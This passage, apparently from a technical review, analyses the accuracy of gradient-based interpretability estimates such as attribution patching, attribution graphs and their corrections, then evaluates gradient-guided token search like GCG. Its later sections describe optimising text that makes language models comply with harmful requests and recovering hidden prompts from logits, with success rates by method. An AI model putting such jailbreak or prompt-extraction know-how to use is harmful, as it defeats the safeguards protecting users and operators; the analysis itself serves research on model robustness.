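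How well the estimates identify the top heads depends on whether heads are ranked on one prompt or many. For individual prompts, the five heads with the highest estimates included on average 78% to 88% of the measured top five on the name task, but only 31% to 47% on factual prompts. Random choice would find about 1% in Pythia-410M, so even the factual estimates are better than chance. When Zhang and Wang averaged each head's scores over all prompts before ranking, the estimated and measured top fives contained the same heads in five of seven tests, including Gemma's factual prompts.

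Averaging estimates across prompts improves the ranking of components but doesn't necessarily correct the estimated effect sizes. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that a component's error tends to recur with the same sign across prompts, so the errors don't cancel.

A good overall ranking can still misplace an important head. In GPT-2 Small, head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) has a measured effect of 0.765 on the name task, which ranks it 7th of 144 heads. Its attribution patching estimate is 0.174, about 4.4 times smaller, which ranks it 27th. The top 20 heads by estimate include all of the measured top 20 except L4H11.

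Attribution patching may be accurate on one model and not on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied it to two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates for π0.5 were nearly useless, but this could not be detected from the estimates alone.

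### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs handle curvature differently, by replacing parts of the model with linear ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. The transcoder uses millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as basketball or a number ending in 6.

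For each prompt they then build a substitute for the model. The features take the place of the feed-forward layers, and the attention weights and normalisation factors keep the values they had on that prompt. Constant corrections make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so the substitute's output matches the model's exactly. Apart from the threshold that decides whether a feature is active, everything between two features is now linear:

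contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the gradient through the frozen network. The input to each feature is the sum of these contributions, with no remainder from curvature. The graph shows the contributions as arrows from the prompt's tokens through the features to the output.

As with Golden's frozen networks, the substitute matches the model exactly only on the original prompt. The error now comes from the substitute rather than the estimate. Without the constant corrections and the frozen parts, a substitute using the best transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the model on only half of a set of test prompts.

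Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by removing features from the real model. To predict one feature's influence on another, they multiplied the strengths of the arrows along each path between them and added up the products. Over 20 prompts, the predicted influence had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured change in the second feature when the first was removed.

That figure is encouraging, but the test was lenient because the attention weights stayed frozen in the real model too, which left out any effect that works by changing attention. The direct arrows are therefore, as the paper puts it, "nearly forced to be confirmed", and only the effects that pass through other features are a real test. In a broader comparison, the substitute and the model responded similarly to a change one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew from layer to layer,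 and the sizes of the responses diverged much more than their directions.

The case studies mostly tested the direction of effects. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph contained one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which has a different last digit but is about the same size. Such tests often required pushing a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value, because setting it to zero had too little effect. The researchers also usually chose the range of layers where the intervention worked best. The results support the claim that a path exists, but they give little evidence of how much of the answer it accounts for.

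Freezing attention also hides some mechanisms altogether. For example, when a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended, the model answers "B" for 1945. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model selected B as the correct option, because that step occurs when the model computes where to attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

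The constant corrections can also hide a mechanism. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal's source because nearly everything in the graph above the scrambled words was a correction term with no known cause.

### Which circuit claims survive

A claim that an attention head contributes to an answer is safe if someone has patched that head and measured the effect. The gradient estimate was then used only to choose which head to test, so its error doesn't affect the claim. The same is true of a claim about a path in an attribution graph, as long as the intervention allowed attention patterns to change or the claim is limited to fixed attention patterns.

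It is much riskier to claim that a component plays no part because its estimate is low. A researcher who measured only the top 20 heads by estimate in GPT-2 would never have tested L4H11. In a model with 144 heads, the researcher can avoid this by measuring them all. Measuring billions of neurons is impossible, so the most a researcher can do is sample those outside the top estimates and put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

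A measured effect of zero applies only to the chosen pair of prompts. If a head has the same activation on both, then a′ − a is zero and so is its measured effect, however much the model relies on that head. Heads that detect that the sentence is about giving something could easily have the same activation on both prompts when only a name changes.

Claims about relative importance also need measurements. The errors in the table are large enough to reverse the order of two heads with similar effects, and the order can be wrong even when the effects are far apart, as with L4H11. Estimates averaged over many prompts are better evidence of which few heads matter most in a task, but weak evidence of why the model gave a particular answer to a factual question.

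A claim that a whole circuit produces a behaviour needs a different test, because components interact. Zhang, Zheng and Wang point out that measuring each component's effect accurately doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit. The direct test is to patch everything outside the circuit at once and check whether the behaviour remains. This test uses no gradients, so a circuit that passes is sufficient for the behaviour on the tested prompts, even if the gradient estimates used to find it were poor. The circuit may still omit a component like L4H11 if the remaining heads can do the task without it.

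## Correcting attribution patching

Attribution patching underestimated the effect of head L4H11 by a factor of more than four, enough that the head could be left out of a circuit without anyone noticing. Several methods try to correct such estimates. Activation patching gives a component's exact effect with one extra forward pass, so correcting a single estimate is worthwhile only if it takes less compute than that pass.

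### Repairs for saturated attention and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues designed a fix for each of the two causes of underestimates they had found, and called the combined method AtP*.

The repair for saturated attention applies to queries and keys. Patching a query changes the attention weights, and the new weights change the output. Ordinary attribution patching uses a gradient for both steps. AtP* calculates the new weights exactly and uses a gradient only for the second step:

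estimate = (new attention weights − old attention weights) · gradient with respect to the weights

In the earlier two-position example, an attention weight fell from 99.8% to 12%, but the gradient predicted a fall to only 97.8%. Recomputing the softmax removes this error, but not any error from later layers. Doing so for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

GradDrop corrects for cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. The component in the earlier example had a direct effect of +5 and an indirect effect of −4, but its estimated total effect was zero. If the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through a single later layer, dropping that layer gives an estimate of 5, and dropping any other layer gives 0. GradDrop divides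 the sum by 11 instead of 12, because dropping the component's own layer always gives 0, so the score is 0.45.

The true effect is +1, so the score has the wrong size and no sign. But it is no longer zero, which may be enough to prompt a researcher to measure the component. Kramár and colleagues tested only whether AtP* finds the most important components, not whether its effect sizes are right. They recommend GradDrop mainly for single prompt pairs, since averaging over many pairs already reduces cancellation.

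Researchers can estimate an upper bound on the size of any effect that attribution patching missed. They patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. A statistical test then converts the difference into an upper bound. The test assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is least trustworthy when components can substitute for each other.

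Zhang and Wang tested AtP* on Pythia-410M. It lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for the inputs to neurons. These results are weak evidence about the original method, because Zhang and Wang wrote their own version and describe GradDrop differently, as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes.

### Averaging gradients along the patch

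Integrated gradients along the path from a component's activation a to its patched value a′ match the measured effect if the researcher moves only that component and uses enough points. But each point takes a forward and a backward pass. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ten points per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching needs only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so this method is useful mainly as a benchmark for other corrections.

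A version called EAP-IG takes less compute because it moves all components at once. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as averaging gradients over blends of the two prompts' input embeddings. The number of passes depends only on the number of blends, not on the number of components in the model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, offers EAP-IG alongside methods that search for circuits without gradients, so users can compare the resulting circuits.

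EAP-IG scores include shares of joint effects, so they don't estimate the effect of patching one component alone. In the earlier example f = x₁x₂, moving both inputs from 0 to 1 gives each a score of 0.5, although changing only one of them leaves f at 0.

### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang instead add the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = a′ − a, the corrected estimate is

gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

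For an activation with 4,096 entries, the Hessian H has almost 17 million. The correction needs only the product Hδ, which a computer can find without forming H:

1. Compute the gradient g at a, and keep a record of the calculation so that g can itself be differentiated.
2. Multiply g by δ to get a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to a while holding δ fixed. The result is Hδ.
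3. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ and halve it.

For example, let M = x²y and move from (1, 2) to (2, 3), so δ = (1, 1). The gradient is (2xy, x²), which is (4, 1) at the start, so the first-order estimate is 5. The dot product of the gradient with δ is 2xy + x². Its derivatives are 2y + 2x and 2x, so Hδ = (6, 2) at the start. Half the dot product of Hδ with δ is 4, so the corrected estimate is 9, compared with a true change of 10.

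This takes one forward and two backward passes.

### When the correction overshoots

Adding the quadratic term approximates the function with a parabola, which can be inaccurate far from the starting point. For example, tanh(x) rises by only 0.24 as x goes from 1 to 4, because the curve flattens out. At x = 1 its slope is 0.42 and its second derivative is −0.64, so the first-order estimate is 3 × 0.42 = 1.26. The quadratic term is ½ × 9 × (−0.64) = −2.88, which makes the corrected estimate −1.62. The correction makes the error larger and gives the estimate the wrong sign, because the parabola peaks at about x = 1.66 and then falls steeply.

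Splitting the patch into K equal steps reduces this problem. The method recomputes the gradient and quadratic term at the start of each step, then adds up the results. For the tanh example, two steps give −0.11 and five give 0.19, close to the true 0.24.

The limit on the remainder shows why this works. One step of length ‖δ‖ has a remainder of at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. Each of K shorter steps has a remainder at most K³ times smaller, and there are K of them, so the total is at most

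L₃‖δ‖³ / (6K²)

Five steps therefore shrink the limit by a factor of 25, at the cost of ten backward passes instead of two.

### Errors before and after

These are Zhang and Wang's errors for the five attention heads with the largest measured effects:

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, name swaps | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
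| Llama-3.1-8B, factual prompts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual prompts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, name swaps | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, name swaps | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well for most name swaps but barely helps on factual prompts. On Pythia-410M, using one step made the error more than twice as large, as in the tanh example, while using five steps made it slightly smaller than the uncorrected error.

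The errors on factual prompts more likely come from a mismatch between the patches and the gradient calculations than from using too few points along the path. On the three smaller models, five-step correction and ten-point integrated gradients left errors of 32% to 64% on these prompts, but the two methods' errors were within half a percentage point of each other. Two different calculations are unlikely to agree so closely unless both follow the path accurately.

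One step removed 72% to 90% of the error for typical heads, whose errors were already small, and 56% to 67% for the inputs to neurons. The overall ranking of heads hardly changed, but some important heads moved. L4H11's estimate rose to 0.404, still only about half its measured effect, and its rank improved from 27th to 12th. The top 20 heads by corrected estimate were the same as the top 20 by measured effect.

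These results don't show that the correction saves compute. Zhang and Wang describe it as the only second-order correction practical for models with 8 billion parameters or more, but they also had to patch every head exactly to calculate the errors in the table. Exact patching takes one forward pass per head, while correcting each head separately takes a forward pass and two backward passes.

They also describe a faster calculation that finds Hδ for all components at once. On Pythia-410M, it took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for uncorrected attribution patching. But the shared product includes interactions between components. In the x₁x₂ example, it adds 0.5 to each input's estimate, although the uncorrected estimate of zero was exact.

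Such interactions can be large. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that in Qwen3-8B, with all 1,152 heads included, the combined size of a head's interactions with the other heads was 77 times its own curvature for the median head. Randomly flipping the signs of the components' changes and averaging over many products would cancel the interactions, but it takes more compute and leaves noise.

### A score for doubtful estimates

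Zhang and Wang divide the size of the quadratic term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score:

|δᵀHδ| / (2 |first-order estimate|)

A score near 0 means the correction would barely change the estimate, while a score near 1 means it could double the estimate or cancel it. L4H11 scores 1.32, and the tanh example scores 2.3.

On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the heads and neurons tested. It caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, and 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. Out of 1,000 components, it would flag 400, of which 144 would have errors above 50%, and miss about 18 more with errors that large.

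The score uses only the curvature at the starting point. If x moves from 0 to 4, the first-order estimate of the change in tanh(x) is 4, but the true change is about 1. The second derivative at 0 is zero, so the score is also zero despite this error.

On the name task in GPT-2, correcting only the components with a score above 0.1 achieved 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute. This saving requires a way to approximate the score with little computation, because the exact score contains the same δᵀHδ term as the correction. Once a researcher has computed that term, adding the correction takes no extra compute. The score is more useful for deciding which components to evaluate with five steps or, more simply, with an exact patch.

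### Learning from a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, which Zhang, Zheng and Wang introduced in October 2026, uses exact patches of some components to correct attribution patching's estimates for the rest. It relies on many components having similar errors in their estimates.

For a single prompt, the method ranks the neurons in a layer by the size of their estimates and splits them into eight equal groups. It patches eight random neurons from each group, 64 in total, and finds the median error. It then adds this median to the estimate for every neuron it has not patched and uses another 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. Suppose five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and −0.50. Adding the median, 0.03, would improve most estimates, but the outlier pulls the mean down to −0.076, and adding that would make most of them worse.

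On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP cut the average error by 17% on name prompts, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual prompts, compared with using the same running time for exact patches of the top estimates and leaving the others uncorrected. Both methods found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so the gain came mostly from better estimates of thousands of small effects. This improvement makes totals more accurate but would rarely change which neurons belong in a circuit.

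The shift helps when most of the unmeasured errors have the same sign and similar sizes. It also has to remove more error than the 64 sampled patches would have removed if used on the largest estimates instead. The sample must be representative too. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang took the median error from only the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift increased the error in eight of nine tests.

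For many prompts of the same kind, Guided-AP corrects attention heads individually. It patches some heads on 50 calibration prompts to measure each one's average error, then adds that error to the head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual prompts, this cut the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with uncorrected averages. The calibration covered only 13% to 18% of the heads, so a small group of heads must have caused most of the error.

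A learned correction reduces a head's error only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05 in the other direction, but a correction of 0.25 leaves 0.15. On name prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, the corrections raised the error by 52%. Zhang, Zheng and Wang suspect that the calibration was biased, because the method patches each head on the prompts where its estimate is largest. Where the corrections helped, they made up for the calibration time only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts, and patching the top estimates was better for shorter analyses.

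### Running times on the same neurons

Zhang, Zheng and Wang also compared several methods on 30 groups of prompts per task. These are the results for name prompts in Gemma-2-9B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons. Each method's error is the sum of its absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
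| Exact patches of the top estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, eight points | 1.31% | 147 |
| Guided-AP, 256 exact patches | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0% | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. The corrections were accurate, since they reduced the error almost as much as exact patches of the same neurons did, but most of the error was in neurons outside those 256.

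Part of the time difference may come from the software. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches, but the patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time. The time difference is still strong evidence that the multi-step correction doesn't save compute, especially since Zhang and Wang helped develop both methods.

### Changing the backward pass

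RelP and GIM, two rival methods, cost about as much as uncorrected attribution patching. They keep the single backward pass but change its rules.

*RelP* replaces the slope of an activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. For Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), this ratio is sigmoid(x). In the earlier example, where x moved from −5 to 2, the gradient predicted a change of −0.19 and the true change was +1.80. The ratio at −5 is 0.0067, so RelP predicts +0.05, which has the right sign but is far too small. RelP also holds the normalisation factors fixed. In models with gated activations, it halves the gradient where two signals are multiplied, to avoid counting the same change twice.

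On 100 name prompts, RelP raised the Pearson correlation with measured effects from 0.006 to 0.956 for feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large. In Qwen2-7B, one of the largest models in the test, the correlation rose only from 0.471 to 0.622. For attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, it fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962. These correlations don't measure whether the estimates are the right size.

RelP has had mixed results in tests by other researchers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that it works well for connections between large modules in Llama 3.1 models. But in Im and colleagues' experiment on the influence of a user's opinion, the size of each edit predicted measured effects better than RelP did. The choice of method may matter most for feed-forward layers. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains its scores instead of deriving them from a gradient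 formula, reports that these layers accounted for most of its disagreement with older methods.

GIM, by Edin and colleagues, estimates the effect of changing several interacting components together. This matters when two positions carry the same information, because attention can then shift from one to the other.

To detect such cases, GIM recomputes the softmax during the backward pass at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more even. Suppose three positions have scores of 0, 0 and −6, and only the first two carry the answer. The third position's weight is 0.1%, so the gradients with respect to the first two scores are almost zero. Doubling the temperature raises that weight to 2.4% and makes the gradients at least nine times larger. GIM also freezes normalisation and halves the gradient at products, as RelP does.

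Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which builds circuits of different sizes from a method's top-ranked connections. One of its scores, CPR, averages the share of the model's performance that these circuits recover. GIM scored 2.13 on average, EAP-IG 1.56, uncorrected attribution patching 0.93 and random choice 0.27. A score above 1 means the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when they leave out connections that work against that answer. On a second score, which penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, GIM did only about as well as EAP-IG.

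GIM is a poor choice for estimating the effects of single heads. In Zhang and Wang's tests, it raised the error for the top five heads from 18% to 55% on GPT-2 name swaps and from 53% to 71% on factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. But measuring the effects of single connections exactly doesn't guarantee a high circuit score. In the three benchmark tests that included exact patching, its CPRs were 2.30, 1.21 and 0.85, while GIM's were 2.24, 2.02 and 2.47.

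## Gradient-guided token search

A token search can tolerate much larger errors in the gradient estimate than a claim about a circuit can, because the search runs the model on some of the candidates selected using the gradient before it changes the text. To measure how much the gradient contributes, researchers have replaced these candidates with random tokens and kept the rest of the search the same. The gradient usually helps, but much less than one would expect from a method that scores a whole vocabulary at once.

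### The search loop

A harmless use of token search is feature visualisation, which means searching for text that activates a chosen model feature as strongly as possible. *ADAPT* does this for sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One feature responds to text about Marvel films and another to text about magnets. A search for text that activates both produced a string containing "Stark magnet", apparently a reference to the Marvel character Tony Stark.

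The usual search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The version in *ADAPT* starts with ten tokens and repeats these steps 50 times:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current text to get the gradient at every position.
2. Pick a position at random, rank every token in the vocabulary by its first-order estimate there, and keep the top 512 as a shortlist.
3. Draw 32 tokens at random from the shortlist and run the model on the text with each of them in place.
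4. Keep the text with the highest measured activation.

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the shortlist contains 0.2% of it. The gradient only determines which tokens are on the shortlist. Their order within it has no effect, because step 3 samples at random and the choice in step 4 depends only on measured effects.

The same loop can recover a hidden prompt when the researcher knows the logits the model produced for it. The researcher searches for a text that produces the same logits and scores each candidate by the distance between its logits and the known ones, which is zero for the right text.

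Older methods rely on the gradient to different degrees. HotFlip, in its simplest form, makes the replacement with the best estimate without running the model to check it. AutoPrompt runs the model on several candidates and keeps the best. A search can also use no gradient and draw its candidates at random from the whole vocabulary. Comparing this random search with GCG shows how much the gradient contributes.

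### Gradient rankings and true rankings

Wang and colleagues proved that GCG's top-ranked token is the best choice under the linear approximation, and also tested how well the gradient's ranking matches the ranking by actual loss. They took 20 prompts from a search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests, and picked four random positions in each. At each position, they tried every token in the vocabulary and recorded the loss. This took about 2.6 million forward passes for each model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and about 10 million for Llama-3, which has 128,256 tokens.

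They compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) defines the agreement at depth d, A_d, as the share of the top d items that two rankings have in common. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted sum of the agreements at all depths:

RBO = (1 − p)/p × (A₁p + A₂p² + A₃p³ + …)

The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall with depth. Suppose the true order of four tokens is A, B, C, D and the gradient's order is B, A, D, C. The agreements at depths 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 2/3 and 1. If all four depths count equally, the score is 0.67. If each depth counts half as much as the one before, the score drops to 0.42 because the disagreement about the top token counts more.

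These are the scores that Wang and colleagues report:

| Ranking | Llama-3 8B | Llama-2 7B | Mistral-v0.3 | Vicuna-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.517 | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.507 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.498 | 0.50 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ranking by gradient is only marginally better than a random order. For comparison, they cite scores above 0.90 for gradient rankings in image models.

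### What the overlap score leaves out

The random rankings' score of 0.50 shows that the measure gave almost no extra weight to the top of the list. Two random orders of N tokens share, on average, a fraction d/N of their top d tokens. Averaged equally over all depths, this fraction is 0.50 for any vocabulary size. Weights that favour the top would give a far lower score. *Unsupervised Word Polysemy Quantification with Multiresolution Grids of Contextual Embeddings* (2020) uses p = 0.98, which puts 86% of the weight on the first 50 positions. With that setting, two random orders of 32,000 tokens would score about 0.002.

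Wang and colleagues' scores look like what *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) calls average overlap, in which every depth counts equally, although they describe the measure as emphasising the top of the ranking. If so, the first 256 depths carry only 0.8% of the weight in a 32,000-token vocabulary and 0.2% in Llama-3's. The scale is also narrower than it seems, because an exactly reversed ranking scores about 0.31 instead of zero.

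A search only needs some good tokens on its shortlist, but having them there barely raises the average overlap score. Suppose the gradient's top 256 tokens at a position include 64 of the true best 256, and its ranking is otherwise random. A random shortlist would include only about two of the best 256, so the gradient's shortlist has about 31 times as many. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, the gradient's overlap score would still be only about 0.508, slightly higher than any of the three models with that vocabulary size achieved.

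This doesn't show that the real shortlists were that good. A gradient could also score 0.507 by separating mediocre tokens from bad ones slightly better than chance, while identifying none of the best ones. Wang and colleagues measured the loss for every token, so counting the tokens on each shortlist that lower the loss could show how good the shortlists were.

The scores of 0.90 for images and 0.51 for text also don't show how much worse gradients work for text, because ordering 56 items well is a different task from ordering 32,000. The image scores come from *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (2023), which calibrated the measure on lists of 28 or 56 items because the scores depend on list length. It also found that gradient scores were excellent substitutes for measured ones only for some kinds of change to an image.

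### Success at equal steps and at equal time

Wang and colleagues then ran whole searches on 200 harmful requests, using either the gradient or random choice to select candidates. Another model judged whether each search had succeeded. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Selection | Llama-3, 500 steps | Llama-3, 1,000 steps | Llama-2, 500 steps | Llama-2, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
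| Gradient | 44.5 | 59.0 | 53.5 | 63.5 |
| Random | 33.5 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 37.5 |

After the same number of steps (1,000), the gradient was clearly better, by 12 points on Llama-3 and 26 on Llama-2. (An appendix gives 69.5% instead of 63.5% for the gradient on Llama-2, which would widen the gap.) On Mistral and Vicuna, both kinds of selection succeeded at least 98.5% of the time within 500 steps, which left little room for a difference.

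But a gradient step took 85% longer than a random one, so a random search can complete about 925 steps in the time that 500 gradient steps take. The fairest comparison in the table is therefore between 500 gradient steps and 1,000 random ones. On Llama-3, random selection is then slightly ahead, 47.0% to 44.5%, but the difference is well within the noise for 200 requests. On Llama-2, the gradient still leads by 53.5% to 37.5%, a difference of about three times its standard error.

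The gradient's advantage also depends on the rest of the search. Wang and colleagues tried both gradient-based and random token selection in a staged search that supplies better starting texts. With those starting texts, the gradient made little difference, even when both versions ran for the same number of steps. After 1,000 steps on Llama-3, the gradient version succeeded 77.5% of the time and the random version 76.5%. On Llama-2, both succeeded at least 99% of the time.

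### A small enrichment can double the speed

A nearly random gradient ranking can still make a search clearly better, because the search needs only one good candidate per step. Suppose 0.1% of all token replacements improve the current text, and each step tests 512 random ones. The chance of finding at least one improvement is 1 − 0.999⁵¹² = 40%. If the 512 come instead from a gradient shortlist with twice the share of improvements, 0.2%, the chance rises to 64%.

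| | Random candidates | Gradient shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates that help | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Chance of an improvement per step | 40% | 64% |
| Average steps per improvement | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Average time per improvement, if a gradient step takes 85% longer | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The last row gives times in units of one random step. The gradient search makes more progress per step but less per minute, similar to the results on Llama-3.

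This enrichment would not show up in the overlap score. In a 32,000-token vocabulary, 0.1% is 32 helpful tokens per position. On average, a random shortlist of 256 tokens contains about 0.25 helpful tokens, and the gradient's shortlist contains about 0.5. The extra 0.25 changes the average overlap by less than 0.0001.

How much a given enrichment helps also depends on how hard the search is. If 5% of all replacements help, 512 random draws will almost certainly include several, and doubling the share can at most increase the size of the gain. This may be why the choice of candidates made no difference on Mistral and Vicuna, where almost every search succeeded. If only one replacement in a million helps, the chance of an improvement per step is about 0.05% without the gradient and 0.1% with it. The gradient search then needs half as many steps, so it would be slightly faster overall even if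 each step took 85% longer.

The 85% depends on the setup. A backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so one gradient, which requires both, takes about as much computation as three forward passes. That adds less than 1% to the computation needed to evaluate 512 candidates. The extra time that Wang and colleagues measured probably reflects memory limits, software or a smaller number of candidates. If the gradient added only 1% to the time for each step in the example, the gradient search would need 1.6 units of time per improvement instead of 2.9, making it easily the faster search.

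### Fourteen methods with equal compute

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, compared 14 search methods under a shared limit on arithmetic operations instead of steps or time. The methods again searched for texts that make a model comply with harmful requests, on four Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Each method ran on 15 requests with three random seeds per model, for 180 runs per method. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods in every run by the lowest loss they reached, then averaged the ranks.

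| Method | How it chooses replacements | Approximate mean rank out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient shortlist, then measured loss | 3 |
| GCG | Gradient shortlist, then measured loss | 4.5 |
| RAL | Random shortlist, then measured loss | 5 |
| HotFlip | Gradient's first choice, no measurement | Last |

Two methods are statistically distinguishable only if their mean ranks differ by at least 1.48. By that threshold, PAL clearly beat RAL, which is the same method with random numbers in place of the gradient. But RAL was statistically tied with GCG, the standard gradient method.

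PAL and RAL tested similar numbers of candidates over a whole run, but PAL tested 128 per step and RAL tested 32, so RAL could update its text about four times as often with the same compute. Some of the difference between their results may come from these more frequent updates rather than from the gradient. PAL and GCG both use gradients, but their mean ranks are about 1.5 apart, so other details of a search can matter almost as much as having a gradient.

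HotFlip's result is the clearest evidence against relying on the gradient estimate alone. HotFlip needs only one forward and one backward pass per step, so it could take around 170 steps for every GCG step, but it was still significantly worse than every other method, including RAL. In these searches, testing random candidates worked better than accepting the gradient's top choice without testing it, and testing candidates chosen by the gradient worked best.

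The order was fairly stable. PAL also came first and HotFlip last at three smaller compute limits. Methods that reached a lower loss generally succeeded more often (a Spearman correlation of 0.90). Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the test on four embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors for search engines. Methods that use a gradient shortlist had the three best mean ranks there. However, mean ranks don't show the size of a difference, so PAL would get the same rank whether it beat RAL by a wide margin or a tiny one in each run.

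These results fit those of Wang and colleagues if the gradient modestly raises the share of good candidate tokens. The gradient helps when searches run for the same number of steps, but its advantage shrinks or disappears when they run for the same time and gradients are slow to compute. It helps again when searches use the same amount of arithmetic, because a gradient requires little of it, though a random search with different settings can match an ordinary gradient search.

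### Where the helpful tokens are

*ADAPT* provides more direct evidence of enrichment because it recorded where helpful tokens ranked by gradient. The experiment used 50 features and texts saved from earlier GCG searches. For each text, it drw 64 replacement tokens from the gradient's top 1,024 and 64 from the tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that position. It then measured which replacements increased the feature's activation.

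Improvements were spread almost evenly across the gradient's top 1,024 tokens, so a token near rank 900 was about as likely to help as one near rank 100. The largest improvements, however, were disproportionately near the top. Counting improvements would therefore understate the gradient's value, because a search keeps the best candidate it finds.

The shortlist may still be better than chance despite the even spread. The top 1,024 tokens make up only 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary, so the result compares very good ranks with slightly less good ones. When *ADAPT* drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common at the better gradient ranks.

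The pattern was different for tokens to which the model assigned high probability. Many of the tokens that helped were at the top of the gradient's ranking, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting, was at the very bottom. The gradient seems to systematically underestimate how much such tokens help, and a longer shortlist wouldn't include them unless it covered nearly the whole vocabulary.

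This is a good reason to combine the gradient with other sources of candidates. *ADAPT* introduces a search method that begins with a beam search, which extends several texts at once with likely tokens and needs no gradient. The method then alternates at random between gradient shortlists and the model's own predictions. Across 486 features, it reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% and a higher activation than a pure beam search for 84.0%. It also keeps several groups of texts apart so that they don't all converge on one solution, and the mix of candidates may therefore not account for all of the improvement.

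GCG reached a higher activation than the beam search on 56.4% of the features overall. It did best in the early layers, while the beam search was slightly ahead in the last ones. Curvature could explain this difference between layers, because more nonlinear operations separate late-layer features from the input tokens. But late features may be harder to find for other reasons, and *ADAPT* didn't measure the error of the gradient estimates by layer.

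### Getting stuck

Even a perfect ranking of single replacements wouldn't guarantee a good result, because a search that changes one token at a time can get stuck when two replacements help only if both are made.

*ADAPT* tested how much this matters by running GCG several times from the same starting text, changing only the random draws. For a set of 50 features weighted towards hard ones, the final activations from one starting text typically differed by 20% of the highest activation found in a large collection of ordinary text. The starting text mattered too, with text written by the model leading to a better result than random tokens in 62% of cases.

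With this much variation, a single run of each method is weak evidence about which is better. The variation also limits how much a more accurate estimate could help, since some searches fail because of an early choice that really was the best single replacement at the time.

Wang and colleagues prove a more general limit. They show how to encode a logic puzzle in a two-layer network so that an input with a low enough loss exists only if the puzzle has a solution. The search problem is therefore NP-hard, so no method, with or without gradients, can solve it efficiently for every network unless P equals NP. This is a worst-case result, and real language models may be much easier to search than a network built to encode a puzzle.

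### Searching only nearby tokens

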